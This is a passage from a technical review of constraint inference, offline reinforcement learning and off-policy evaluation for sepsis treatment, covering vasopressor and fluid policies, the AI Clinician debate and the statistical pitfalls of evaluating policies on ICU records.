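Researchers can also write the limits themselves. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds one penalty point for each of three conditions: a vasopressor dose above a set maximum, a lactate above 4.0 mmol/L, and an oxygen saturation below 88%. Doctors can read and dispute these numbers more easily than they can a neural network. However, the lactate condition describes a worrying patient state rather than an action to avoid, so a patient who arrives with a lactate of 5 mmol/L exceeds the limit before anyone has treated them.

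*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) combines limits on vital signs with a mechanism that keeps the policy close to situations in clinicians' records. This also steers the policy away from actions nobody took, but it does so because the records contain too little evidence to predict what would happen. That caution makes sense whether or not clinicians had a rule against those actions.

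The Constraint Transformer and many methods with hand-written costs limit the expected (average) cost, so a policy can stay under the limit while occasionally doing something very dangerous. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* warns that limiting the average may not be enough when a rare violation is severe, and suggests that individual actions may need their own guardrails.

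### Limits shared by people with different goals

One way to find real prohibitions is to look for behavior that people avoid whatever they are trying to do. For example, a kitchen robot should not break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) note that constraint learning typically forbids everything the expert did not do. They narrow the constraints by using records of varied tasks. Each new task gives the expert reasons to do things that earlier tasks didn't require, so the learned constraints gradually stop forbidding harmless behavior. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) had already looked for one constraint across several tasks and analyzed which parts of it the demonstrations could reveal.

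For vasopressors, the tasks might be treating septic shock, heart failure and low blood pressure after surgery. If clinicians in all three settings stop at the same dose, even when blood pressure is still low, a shared limit becomes more likely. That limit could still come from an old habit or from a maximum built into the hospital's infusion pumps.

Clinicians also have different priorities, which a program could mistake for prohibitions. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, tried to separate priorities from prohibitions in a simulated grid. Some travelers preferred grass and others preferred rocks, but none could cross water. The program received the number of traveler types and ten routes from each, shuffled together without labels.

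The method starts by guessing which type of traveler produced each route. It then estimates each type's preferences and forbids the unvisited squares whose removal most improves the fit across all the routes. It repeats these steps, using the improved estimates to make better guesses about the travelers. A square that only the rock-lovers avoid can't become forbidden, because the grass-lovers' routes cross it.

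The program identified the water but also forbade some ordinary squares that neither type of traveler had visited. Over 50 runs, it found an average of 95.5% of the truly forbidden squares, and 86.9% of the squares it forbade were in fact forbidden. Allowing for two types of traveler mainly gave a better account of preferences. It made little difference to these figures, which were 93.5% and 85.7% when Shah and colleagues assumed only one type.

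False prohibitions became less common as the program was given more routes, but slightly more common when the grid grew and the number of routes stayed at 20. Clinical data are much sparser. A table with 200 patient groups and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor has 5,000 cells, many of which may have no recorded treatments. Shah and colleagues leave health care to future work and suggest cancer treatment, where patients share limits on toxicity but differ in how much they would endure to live longer. Their method handles only absolute prohibitions, so it would also be poorly suited to limits that clinicians sometimes break.

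### When an absence is informative

If an action would have helped, its absence from the records is stronger evidence that clinicians deliberately avoid it. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) apply this idea to robots in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. Their program learns from safe demonstrations how a robot moves, then generates slightly different behavior that would have earned more reward. Because the expert didn't choose that behavior, the program treats it as possibly forbidden.

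They also use a mathematical condition that holds when somebody does as well as possible within a limit. For a single dose a, with reward r(a) and a limit written as c(a) ≤ 0, it is

r′(a) = λ · c′(a), with λ ≥ 0 and λ · c(a) = 0.

Here r′(a) is the extra reward from a slightly higher dose, and λ measures how strongly the limit constrains the clinicians. Suppose they stop at 0.50. If a higher dose would not help further, r′ is zero, λ can be zero, and no limit is needed to explain the decision. If a higher dose would still help, r′ is positive, so λ must be positive too. The second part of the condition then requires c(a) = 0, so 0.50 is exactly at the limit.

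Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, where they could supply the reward and accurately learn how the robots moved. In a hospital, the program would have to determine whether a particular patient would have benefited from a higher dose. The method defines the right question precisely, but answering it requires a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect, which is hard to get from records.

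### Learning from deaths instead

Patient outcomes can show danger even when clinicians' behavior doesn't. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) looked for treatments to avoid by studying which ones preceded death. They define a medical dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever anyone does.

Their program uses a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. The resulting value, Q_D(s, a), is the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment a in state s, with a minus sign. It assumes the best possible care from then on. A policy is "secure" if

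π(a | s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a).

If a treatment leaves an 80% chance of death, Q_D is −0.8 and the policy may choose that treatment no more than 20% of the time. A second network, with a reward of +1 for recovery, provides a check. The program raises a red flag when the first network estimates at least a 25% risk of death and the second estimates at most a 75% chance of recovery.

Fatemi and colleagues applied this method to 19,611 patients with sepsis in MIMIC, of whom 1,881 died. Among the test patients, the program flagged more than 12% of the treatments given 24 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. It classified 2.7% of the test patients who died as already in a dead end 48 hours before death. Fluid and vasopressor doses rose sharply 4 to 8 hours before the first flag, and the program estimated that safer treatments were available.

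These results show that the program can identify patients who are likely to die, but they are weaker evidence that the flagged treatments contributed to the deaths. Sicker patients get more vasopressor, so high doses would precede many deaths even if the drug prolonged life. Fatemi and colleagues point out that survivors and non-survivors had similar scores before the flag, but the two groups could still have differed in ways the scores didn't measure.

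Another problem is that death is defined as the last entry in the record of a patient who died, which may be hours or days before the death itself. This includes cases where the team had stopped treatment at the patient's request, so the program could treat a dose cut made for comfort care as a cause of death, as could the reward learned from discharge summaries. One of the patients whose notes Fatemi and colleagues present as confirming a dead-end had a discussion of "comfort measures only."

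They did not test the program at another hospital or have clinicians review the treatments it advised against, and they warn against using its flags to decide whether to treat. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applied a risk-sensitive version to 6,188 patients, using hourly windows and marking which values were missing. These changes reduce some of the problems with four-hour tables, but they do not help distinguish a dangerous treatment from one given to a patient who was already dying.

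A program that studies patient deaths can find evidence against a treatment that clinicians use every day, whereas constraint inference can't because it learns from what clinicians avoid. But studying deaths requires examples of the treatment, so the more consistently clinicians follow a safety rule, the less evidence there is in their patients' outcomes about whether the rule is necessary. If clinicians always follow it, no patient receives the forbidden dose and there are no outcomes to study.

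### Separating "never done" from "must not be done"

The three explanations for the missing high dose do predict different things elsewhere in the records.

| Why nobody gave the high dose | What else the records should contain |
|---|---|
| It was dangerous | Patients whose pressure stayed low on a medium dose, while clinicians added another drug or accepted the low pressure |
| It was out of stock | A gap that starts and ends on particular dates, with high doses before or after it |
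| Nobody needed it | Patients whose pressure reached the target on low and medium doses |

The first step is to count only the decisions in which a high dose was a realistic option. Suppose that 18 of the 20 patients reached their blood-pressure target without it, and that for the remaining two it was as attractive as the other options. Those two decisions make the prohibition (3/2)², or 2.25, times as likely as no prohibition, instead of 3,300 times. Readers can judge a study's evidence much better if it reports the number of such decisions than if it reports the total number of records.

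The evidence is stronger still when avoiding a treatment burdens the clinician or patient. If doctors call a specialist, insert another line or tolerate a pressure of 58 to avoid raising the dose, they probably have a reason. Cancelled orders and pharmacists' messages can show what it was. It may also help to compare prescribing before and after a drug warning or a change in the ordering software, much as Scobee and Sastry learned the volunteers' normal routes before putting the obstacle in place.

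Exceptions are often the best evidence, although the strictest methods can't use them. When physicians gave a dose above 0.75, their notes may describe it as a last resort that a senior doctor approved after other drugs had failed. That would suggest a real limit that can be exceeded under certain conditions, and an agent could present both the limit and the conditions to a clinician. If the physicians described the dose as routine, it probably wasn't prohibited.

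## Learning sepsis treatment from patient outcomes

Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) uses clinicians' decisions mainly as evidence of what happens to patients, whereas most of the methods described so far treat them as evidence of what is sensible. A researcher picks a reward, such as survival, and a program uses stored records to search for the treatment policy that would earn the most of it. Because the aim is to do better than the clinicians, the search may include treatments they almost always avoid, even though the records contain few examples of what those treatments do.

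### How Q-learning scores a treatment

Many of these programs use Q-learning. The value Q(s, a) is the total reward that the program expects if a patient in state s gets treatment a now and the best available treatment at every later step. The program starts with guesses and corrects them one recorded step at a time:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward at that step, s′ is the patient's next state, γ is the discount factor and α sets the size of the correction. The "max" is the highest value of any treatment a′ in the next state.

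Suppose survival scores 100 points and death −100. A patient gets a medium dose of norepinephrine. The current value of that dose in the patient's state is 20, and the best treatment in the next state has a value of 40. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a learning rate α of 0.1, the new value is 20 + 0.1 × (39.6 − 20), or about 22. Over many passes through the records, credit for survival at the end of a stay spreads back to the early decisions.

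The formula leaves out what the clinician did next and assumes that the patient will get whichever treatment has the highest value, even if no clinician chose it. The program can therefore combine good decisions from different patients' stays into a policy that no single clinician followed, but it can also favor treatments that look good only by chance.

### Why rarely tried doses look good

Suppose 60% of patients in a particular state survive whatever dose they get, so every dose has a true value of 20. The records contain 400 patients who got the medium dose, and its estimated value is close to 20. Only two patients got the high dose. There is a 36% chance that both survived, in which case the high dose has an estimated value of 100 and the program picks it. If one or both died, the estimate is 0 or −100, and the program picks the medium dose.

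The highest value in this state averages 0.36 × 100 + 0.64 × 20, or about 49, more than twice the true value. The maximum rises when a rare dose has lucky outcomes but doesn't fall when it has unlucky ones. With five such doses instead of one, there is an 89% chance that at least one looks perfect. The update then passes the inflated value back to earlier states.

Unlike a program that learns a game by playing it, an offline program learns only from existing records, so it can't try a high dose and lower the dose's value after a bad result. If it uses a neural network, it will also assign values to doses that nobody received, by extrapolating from the others. Treatments that clinicians avoid for safety are therefore among those with the least reliable values.

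### Keeping the policy close to the records

Batch-constrained Q-learning deals with this by limiting which treatments the program may consider. In the usual version for a fixed list of doses, the program estimates the behavior policy μ and allows only treatments for which

μ(a | s) / (highest μ in state s) ≥ τ.

If τ is 0.3 and the most common dose went to 60% of similar patients, another dose qualifies only if at least 18% received it. The high dose in the example would not qualify, because only two of 402 patients received it. *medR* (2026) used the method on 7,501 sepsis patients from MIMIC and describes it as a common safe choice.

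Conservative Q-learning keeps every treatment available but adds a penalty to the program's training objective:

κ × average of [ln Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where a is the recorded treatment, the sum covers all possible treatments and κ sets the strength. For each treatment, this pushes the value down in proportion to

exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′) − μ(a | s).

If we rescale the example so that survival is worth 1 point, and the high dose has a value of 1.0 and the medium dose 0.2, then the first term for the high dose is 0.69. Clinicians gave that dose only 0.5% of the time, so the penalty lowers its value sharply. For the medium dose, the first term minus the clinicians' frequency is negative, so the penalty raises its value.

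Both methods restore some of the clinicians' caution but, like constraint inference, they can't determine why a treatment is rare. They also don't protect against harmful patterns that are common. If clinicians in the records often lower norepinephrine as lactate rises, both methods still permit a dose cut, and the conservative penalty may even raise its value.

The two methods can also lead to different policies. In *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU*, Chun (2026) compared them with a program that imitated clinicians. All three gave more vasopressor when blood pressure was lower. Conservative Q-learning matched clinicians about as closely as the imitation program did, while the batch-constrained policy was systematically more cautious than clinicians.

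### The AI Clinician

The best-known system of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. An earlier paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017), trained a neural network on the same problem and cautioned against relying on its policy for the sickest patients, partly because the data included so few of them.

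Komorowski and colleagues trained their system on 17,083 admissions from MIMIC and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units. They used the table format described earlier, with 48 variables, four-hour steps and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Each record covered up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. A clustering program sorted the patients' recorded conditions into 750 states. Each admission scored +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and -100 if the patient had died.

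For each state and action, the program counted how often patients moved to each other state. It then started with a random policy, calculated each state's value under it, switched each state to its best action, and repeated the last two steps until the policy stopped changing. This procedure, called policy iteration, looks for the same best policy as Q-learning. Komorowski and colleagues left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, which works as a simple batch constraint.

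They also tried to exclude patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer aiming for survival. They inferred withdrawal if a patient had received vasopressors, was off them when the data ended, and died within 24 hours of that point. This rule would catch a sudden withdrawal but miss a patient whose norepinephrine fell from 0.30 to 0.10 as lactate rose and who died while still on the lower dose. The pattern in the running example could therefore remain in the data.

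The finished policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. Patients in the test hospitals were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have been on them 30% of the time under the policy. Clinicians' vasopressor doses were very close to the recommended ones 58% of the time, and their fluid doses 36% of the time. When the vasopressor doses differed, clinicians had given less in three cases out of four.

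*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a later reply to critics by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), shows how unusual this advice was. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action, which they offer as evidence that the system does not suggest decisions clinicians almost never make. But in the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, at most 5% of patients had received it. If clinicians had unwritten rules against certain treatments, the policy was most likely to break them in those 237 states.

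### Objections to its advice

The reply mainly addressed *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* by Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019). They built their own version of the system, using one-hour steps and 5,366 MIMIC patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. For one patient, whose mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg for much of a 15-hour period, their version recommended no treatment.

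This is weak evidence about the original system, because the model and the patients were different. Komorowski and colleagues also pointed out that the patient's clinicians had tolerated a pressure of 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor. They thought external factors probably explained this and that the patient may not have belonged in the data. That is plausible, but similar hidden factors could explain some of the many other cases where clinicians gave less vasopressor than the AI Clinician recommended.

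Jeter and colleagues also objected that the reward counted only survival. The program was therefore not directly trained to use vasopressors for raising blood pressure, and it might give them to patients whose pressure was normal. Komorowski and colleagues answered that trials of different blood pressure targets had found no difference in deaths, and that treatments which improve short-term measurements can worsen survival. They wrote that experienced doctors often warn junior colleagues against "making the numbers look good."

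The two groups disagreed most about patients who never received a vasopressor, nearly two-thirds of the total. Jeter and colleagues thought these patients did not need the system's advice. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this treats doctors as the gold standard, when the work was meant to find better treatments than the usual ones. They cited a trial in which early norepinephrine brought shock under control more often. The trial makes their advice more credible, but it tested early norepinephrine in septic shock, and they wanted to apply the strategy to patients with sepsis of any severity.

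The advice to give less fluid had a similar problem. Palmer and colleagues (2019) noted that it was hard to tell whether giving less would improve outcomes or was merely associated with better ones. As with vasopressors, sicker patients tend to get more fluid.

### Adding limits by hand

Members of the original team later added safety rules. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used expert opinion and published research to define four hazardous decisions, and counted how often clinicians in MIMIC had made them. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how much fluid a patient already has.

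| Patient's condition | Decision labeled unsafe | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% of 29,089 cases |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Vasopressor dose above 0.65 | 2.5% of 118,869 |
| Mean arterial pressure of 55 or less and low central venous pressure | No fluid | 53.8% of 661 |
| Normal blood pressure, more than 10 liters of accumulated fluid and high central venous pressure | Fluid at more than 240 ml an hour | 37.4% of 9,409 |

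Festor and colleagues then subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever a decision matched one of these descriptions, and trained a new policy with Q-learning. They found by trial and error that changing the policy's behavior took a penalty of this size. Clinicians had made 21,489 unsafe decisions by these definitions. In the same situations, the original AI Clinician would have made 20,079 and the new version 18,929, 12% fewer than the clinicians.

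The new policy therefore still recommended most of the unsafe decisions it was supposed to avoid, because they were penalized rather than prohibited. The rewards for survival and death differ by 200 points, so the 30-point penalty is equivalent to about 15 percentage points of survival, ignoring discounting. If the program estimates that an unsafe decision raises the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, it will recommend that decision despite the penalty. Estimates for rare decisions tend to be inflated, so it will sometimes do this for a benefit that doesn't exist.

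*Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing with End-to-end Recurrent Q-learning for Dual Vasopressor Control* shapes the list of actions by hand. It combines conservative Q-learning with several ways of expressing a dose, including simple instructions about which way to change it, in response to doctors' complaints that programs recommend doses nobody could use.

### When to start vasopressin

A learned policy is easier to examine when it addresses a narrower question. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) considered only whether to start vasopressin in patients already on norepinephrine. International guidelines suggest considering vasopressin when blood pressure stays too low despite low to moderate doses of norepinephrine, but clinical trials offer little guidance on the best time to start.

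The study covered 14,453 patients with septic shock from 232 hospitals. Kalimouttou and colleagues trained the model on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. At each one-hour step, for up to 120 hours, the model could recommend either starting vasopressin or not. They compared its recommendations with clinicians' decisions for 10,217 patients at other hospitals. The table gives median doses, in micrograms per kilogram per minute, and median times for the patients who started vasopressin.

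| Records | Patients started on vasopressin (clinicians / model) | Norepinephrine dose at the start | Hours after shock began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (MIMIC) | 47% / 87% | 0.28 / 0.16 | 4 / 5 |
| 208 hospitals across the US | 20% / 89% | 0.68 / 0.35 | 6 / 3 |
| 18 hospitals in Pennsylvania | 24% / 87% | 0.60 / 0.20 | 6 / 4 |
| All three | 31% / 87% | 0.37 / 0.20 | 5 / 4 |

The model differed from clinicians mainly in which patients would get vasopressin. It would have started the drug in 8,884 patients, whereas clinicians started it in only 3,186, who were probably sicker, so the medians for dose and time compare different groups. Even when both would have started it, the starting hour matched for only 14% of patients.

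The model may have favored vasopressin so strongly partly because of its reward. According to *OVISS*, an appraisal on The Bottom Line, a website that reviews intensive care research, the model lost 20 points for a death and gained 1 for each hour survived. It also gained 3 points when a score of organ failure improved, and 1 each when lactate fell, low blood pressure recovered or the norepinephrine dose fell. Counting only the points for death and survival, the model would earn the same for a patient who left intensive care after 24 hours as for one who died after 44.

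The point for reducing norepinephrine matters more here because earlier trials had found that vasopressin lets doctors use less of it. Starting vasopressin can therefore earn that point even if the patient is no better off. When Kalimouttou and colleagues weighted all parts of the reward other than death equally, the link between following the model and lower mortality was no longer statistically significant. The same happened when they used two-hour steps.

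The Bottom Line also notes that the training method, a version of Q-learning called fitted Q-iteration, did not penalize choices that clinicians never made in a given state. Having two actions instead of 25 reduces the chances that an action's estimated value is too high by luck. But clinicians still rarely start vasopressin in any particular hour of mild shock, which is where the model departs furthest from practice.

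### New policies, old records

Much of this research still depends on choices made for the AI Clinician. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) notes that sepsis research has consistently used the same data and problem definition. Two studies from August 2026 show the benefits and limits of newer methods.

In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) found the pattern from the running example in a trained model. They tested a program that imitated clinicians on MIMIC by varying each patient's lactate from low to very high and leaving everything else as recorded. As lactate rose, the program's recommended treatment fell by about 15%, then partly recovered at the most extreme values. A second program, which used conservative Q-learning and was not given earlier doses, raised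 treatment steadily by about 10%. The imitator had matched clinicians' doses much more closely, so a researcher who checked only that match would have preferred it.

Ren and Liao attribute the fall to comfort care. They think doctors reduce treatment for dying patients, whose lactate is high, and the program copies the doctors. This is reasonable, but the records don't identify which patients were receiving comfort care, so Ren and Liao could not confirm it. Their measure also combines fluid and vasopressor into one number, so it doesn't show which of them fell.

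The second program differed from the first in several ways, so it is also unclear what made it behave differently. One difference was that its training gave more weight to unusual doses. Ren and Liao intended this weighting to reduce the influence of common but misleading decisions, such as dose cuts in comfort care. But if such cuts are rare among patients with similar measurements, the weighting will increase their influence.

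Their test treats the written guideline as the correct answer. This works well for lactate, where withdrawing treatment from a deteriorating patient is plainly dangerous. But a program that had learned a sound unwritten exception to the guideline would also fail.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, applied conservative Q-learning to steroids, which some doctors use to calm the immune response. They trained a policy on 3,070 MIMIC patients, with one decision a day for up to a week, and tested it on 372 patients from other hospitals. The policy recommended steroids less often than clinicians gave them. On the first day, it recommended them for 55% of patients in MIMIC, compared with the clinicians' 63%, and for 22% in the other hospitals, compared with 47%.

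The policy's sparing use of steroids is hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues excluded patients with no record of receiving them. This removed the patients for whom clinicians had decided against steroids altogether, who are the best source of any unwritten rule about when to withhold the drug. The program learned about days without steroids only from patients who got them at some other time.

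Its values also look inflated, despite the conservative training. Patients scored 1 point if they survived and −1 if they died, plus bonuses of up to 0.15 a day. Since 38.6% of the MIMIC patients died, the average score could not have exceeded about 1.3, even if every patient had earned every bonus for seven days. But the separate evaluation program estimated the value of the clinicians' treatment at 1.84. Zhang and colleagues describe the policy as a source of hypotheses rather than a treatment rule, which seems right.

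### What a disagreement with clinicians means

Researchers often report how far a policy departs from practice, but this gap is little evidence that clinicians made mistakes. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026), for example, measures how likely its policy would be to take the clinician's action, and interprets a low probability to mean that the action was highly suboptimal from the policy's perspective. That interpretation is accurate as a description of the policy.

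Some disagreements with clinicians come from the program alone. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* found that the inputs, the time step, the reward and even the random seed could significantly change a learned sepsis policy. If two training runs recommend different doses for the same patient, at least one must differ from the clinician's dose. Researchers should therefore set aside any disagreement that disappears when they retrain the program.

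Missing information can explain others. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid lost through the skin and breath, which no device records. A program might recommend more fluid for a patient who the doctor can see already has too much. As *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) points out, the standard setup also assumes that fluids and vasopressors are the only treatments under anyone's control, so a doctor who holds the norepinephrine steady while a surgeon drains an abscess may appear to be doing nothing. Sometimes the program has information the doctor lacks. MIMIC dates laboratory results from when staff took the sample, so the AI Clinician could use results that had not yet reached the doctor.

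The vasopressin figures suggest that habit also affects treatment. Clinicians in Boston started the drug in 47% of patients, about twice the rate in the other two groups, although organ failure scores were similar when shock began. Facts known only at the bedside could explain why one patient got vasopressin and another didn't, but they would have to differ greatly between hospitals to explain that gap. Local custom is a more likely explanation, although the datasets may not be fully comparable. Only 1% of the Boston patients are listed as on a ventilator when shock began, against 57% in Pennsylvania, which probably reflects how the records were kept or processed. If custom does explain the gap in vasopressin use, clinicians in at least some of these hospitals could be treating patients better, but the variation doesn't show which hospitals.

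The best candidate for an unwritten rule comes from the untreated low pressures that Festor and colleagues counted. Clinicians gave little or no treatment in more than half of the cases with a pressure below 55, and did so more often when the patient had low lactate, less organ failure and no sedation. Festor and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. They also acknowledge that some dying patients probably remained in the data, and that clinicians may have made some "unsafe" decisions deliberately. For example, doctors sometimes keep blood pressure unusually high after bleeding around the brain. If tolerating low pressure in patients who are otherwise fairly well is a sound rule, the 30-point penalty trained the new policy to break it.

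Later entries in the same records could help settle this. A researcher could follow the untreated patients whose lactate later rose. If clinicians usually started norepinephrine within an hour of the rise, they had probably been watching and had judged the low pressure acceptable until then. If they did nothing, they may have missed the rise or already stopped trying to prolong the patient's life, and neither explanation would justify teaching an agent to leave a pressure of 55 untreated.

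## Estimating whether a learned policy would help patients

A policy that recommends different treatments from the ones clinicians chose could be better or worse for patients. Researchers can't treat the patients in MIMIC again, so they estimate how those patients would have done under the policy. This is off-policy evaluation, which *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* defines as computing the value of one policy given another. A policy's value is the average total reward that patients would collect under it.

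### Reweighting patients whose care matched

The usual method, weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose clinicians happened to do what the policy would have done. Patient i, whose stay earned a total reward Rᵢ, gets the weight

wᵢ = product over all time steps of π(a | s) / μ(a | s),

and the estimated value of the policy is

Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

If the policy recommends exactly one dose at each step, a patient who got a different dose at any step has a weight of zero. The AI Clinician's records have up to 18 steps. If clinicians choose the recommended dose 80% of the time at each step, independently of the other steps, only 1.8% (0.8¹⁸) of patients with 18 steps match at every step, and each has a weight of about 55. If clinicians choose it half the time, about one patient in 262,000 matches. Researchers often give the policy a small chance of choosing other doses, which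 avoids zeros but leaves the weights very uneven.

The effective sample size measures how uneven they are:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw².

If one of 100 patients has a weight of 50 and the other 99 each have a weight of 0.5, the weights add up to 99.5 and their squares to about 2,525. The effective sample size is then 99.5² / 2,525, or about 3.9, so the estimate contains about as much information as one from four equally weighted patients. With 79 survivors among the 99 low-weight patients, the policy's estimated survival rate is about 90% if the high-weight patient survived and 40% if that patient died.

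### Predicting outcomes instead

Fitted Q-evaluation uses a model to predict how patients would do under the policy. It resembles Q-learning, but replaces the highest value in the next state with the average over the treatments the policy would choose:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

If two treatments in the next state have values of 40 and 10, and the policy would choose each half the time, the program uses their average, 25, whereas Q-learning would use the higher value, 40. The program can learn from every recorded step, including those of patients whose care later departed from the policy, so its estimates usually vary less than those obtained by reweighting.

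The method needs records of the treatments that the policy recommends. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* expresses this requirement as π(a | s) ≤ κ · μ(a | s) for some finite κ, where π and μ are the probabilities that the policy and clinicians, respectively, choose treatment a in state s. If a policy always gives a dose that clinicians gave 2% of the time, κ must be at least 50. The paper's error guarantee also assumes that κ gets closer to 1 at later steps, so the policy must increasingly resemble clinicians' practice.

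Doubly robust methods combine prediction with reweighting. For a single decision, the estimate is

average of [V̂(s) + w (R − Q̂(s, a))],

where Q̂ is the predicted result of the treatment the patient got and V̂ is the predicted result under the policy. Suppose a model predicts 80% survival on a medium dose, but only 60% of the patients who got that dose survived. The weighted errors bring the estimate for a policy of always giving the medium dose down to 60%. With enough data, the answer is right if either the predictions or the estimated behavior policy is right. For longer stays, the program adds a correction at each step.

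*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses both a doubly robust estimate and fitted Q-evaluation. It treats agreement between them as more informative than either result alone, because the doubly robust estimate can be distorted by uneven weights and fitted Q-evaluation by bad extrapolation. This approach is sensible, though the two methods share a weakness.

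### How every method can be wrong at once

Suppose 1,000 patients look identical in the records, but half have mottled skin, which nobody wrote down. Suppose also that the dose has no effect on survival.

| | Patients | Share given a high vasopressor dose | Survival on either dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mottled skin | 500 | 80% | 40% |
| Normal skin | 500 | 20% | 90% |

Of the patients given the high dose, 50% survive, compared with 80% of those given the low dose. Overall survival is 65%. If a researcher evaluates a policy of always giving the low dose, weighted importance sampling, fitted Q-evaluation and the doubly robust method all estimate 80% survival, a gain of 15 percentage points. The effective sample size of 500 looks reassuring, but the policy would not save any additional patients.

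Unmeasured confounding occurs when a factor missing from the records affects both the treatment and the outcome. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* checks whether reweighting balances patients' characteristics in sepsis data, but this covers only recorded characteristics. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, warns that these models assume no unmeasured confounding, "which is rarely true."

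### Why patients do best when doctors agree with the model

Researchers also present concordance plots, which show how mortality varies with the gap between the dose each patient received and the dose the model recommends. Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* reports that, for the AI Clinician, mortality was lowest where the doses matched and rose as they diverged.

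The same shape can appear when the model's advice is useless or harmful. In the mottled-skin example, mortality is 20% among patients whose treatment matched the low-dose policy and 50% among the rest. Or take a policy of never giving vasopressors to anyone:

| Patients | Usual dose | Gap from the policy | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Moderately ill | 0.10 | 0.10 | 25% |
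| Severely ill | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |

Mortality rises steadily with the gap, although following this policy would probably kill many of the severely ill patients.

Mortality can also rise on the other side of the plot, where patients got less treatment than the model recommends, because some of them were dying and their doctors had withdrawn treatment. Ren and Liao cite research in which the share of intensive-care deaths that followed withdrawal of life support ranged from 0% to 84%. Good care in general can also explain why patients do better when their treatment matches a policy. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, which trained a policy for herbal prescriptions, cautions that patients whose treatment agreed with its policy may simply have had better-managed care.

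A concordance plot is more persuasive if the researchers also draw one for an obviously bad policy and the two plots look different. The same comparison helps with other estimates of benefit. In more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data, *Position* (2024) found that random treatment sometimes scored better than learned policies, depending on the reward and the evaluation method. Luo (2025), in *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, recommends comparing learned policies with simple rules and with programs that don't use reinforcement learning.

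### Testing the estimators on clinicians' own care

The clinicians' policy provides another test, because researchers already know how their patients did. Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, estimated its value in three ways:

| Method | Clinicians | Learned policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | 8.60 | 9.18 | 0.58 |
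| Fitted Q-evaluation | 17.76 | 18.42 | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 17.50 | 17.80 | 0.30 |

All three methods rate the learned policy higher, but two of them give estimates for the clinicians' care that are about twice the third's. Unless the methods score rewards on different scales, at least one is off by many times the claimed improvement. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* also found large variation and overlapping uncertainty ranges when it compared policies using weighted importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation.

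In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (2025), Lee, Tang and colleagues ran this check on a policy for drugs that remove excess fluid. They trained the policy on 29,765 hospital stays from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on 6,805 from 2019. They estimated mortality under the clinicians' policy at 6.2%, the same as the actual rate.

They also designed the policy to stay close to normal practice. It sorts patients into 60 states and leaves the decision to clinicians in 36 of them, where the choice seemed to make little difference to the outcome. In 22 it recommends what most clinicians already do, and it departs from the majority in only two. For patients who passed through those two states, estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, a difference of 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.7).

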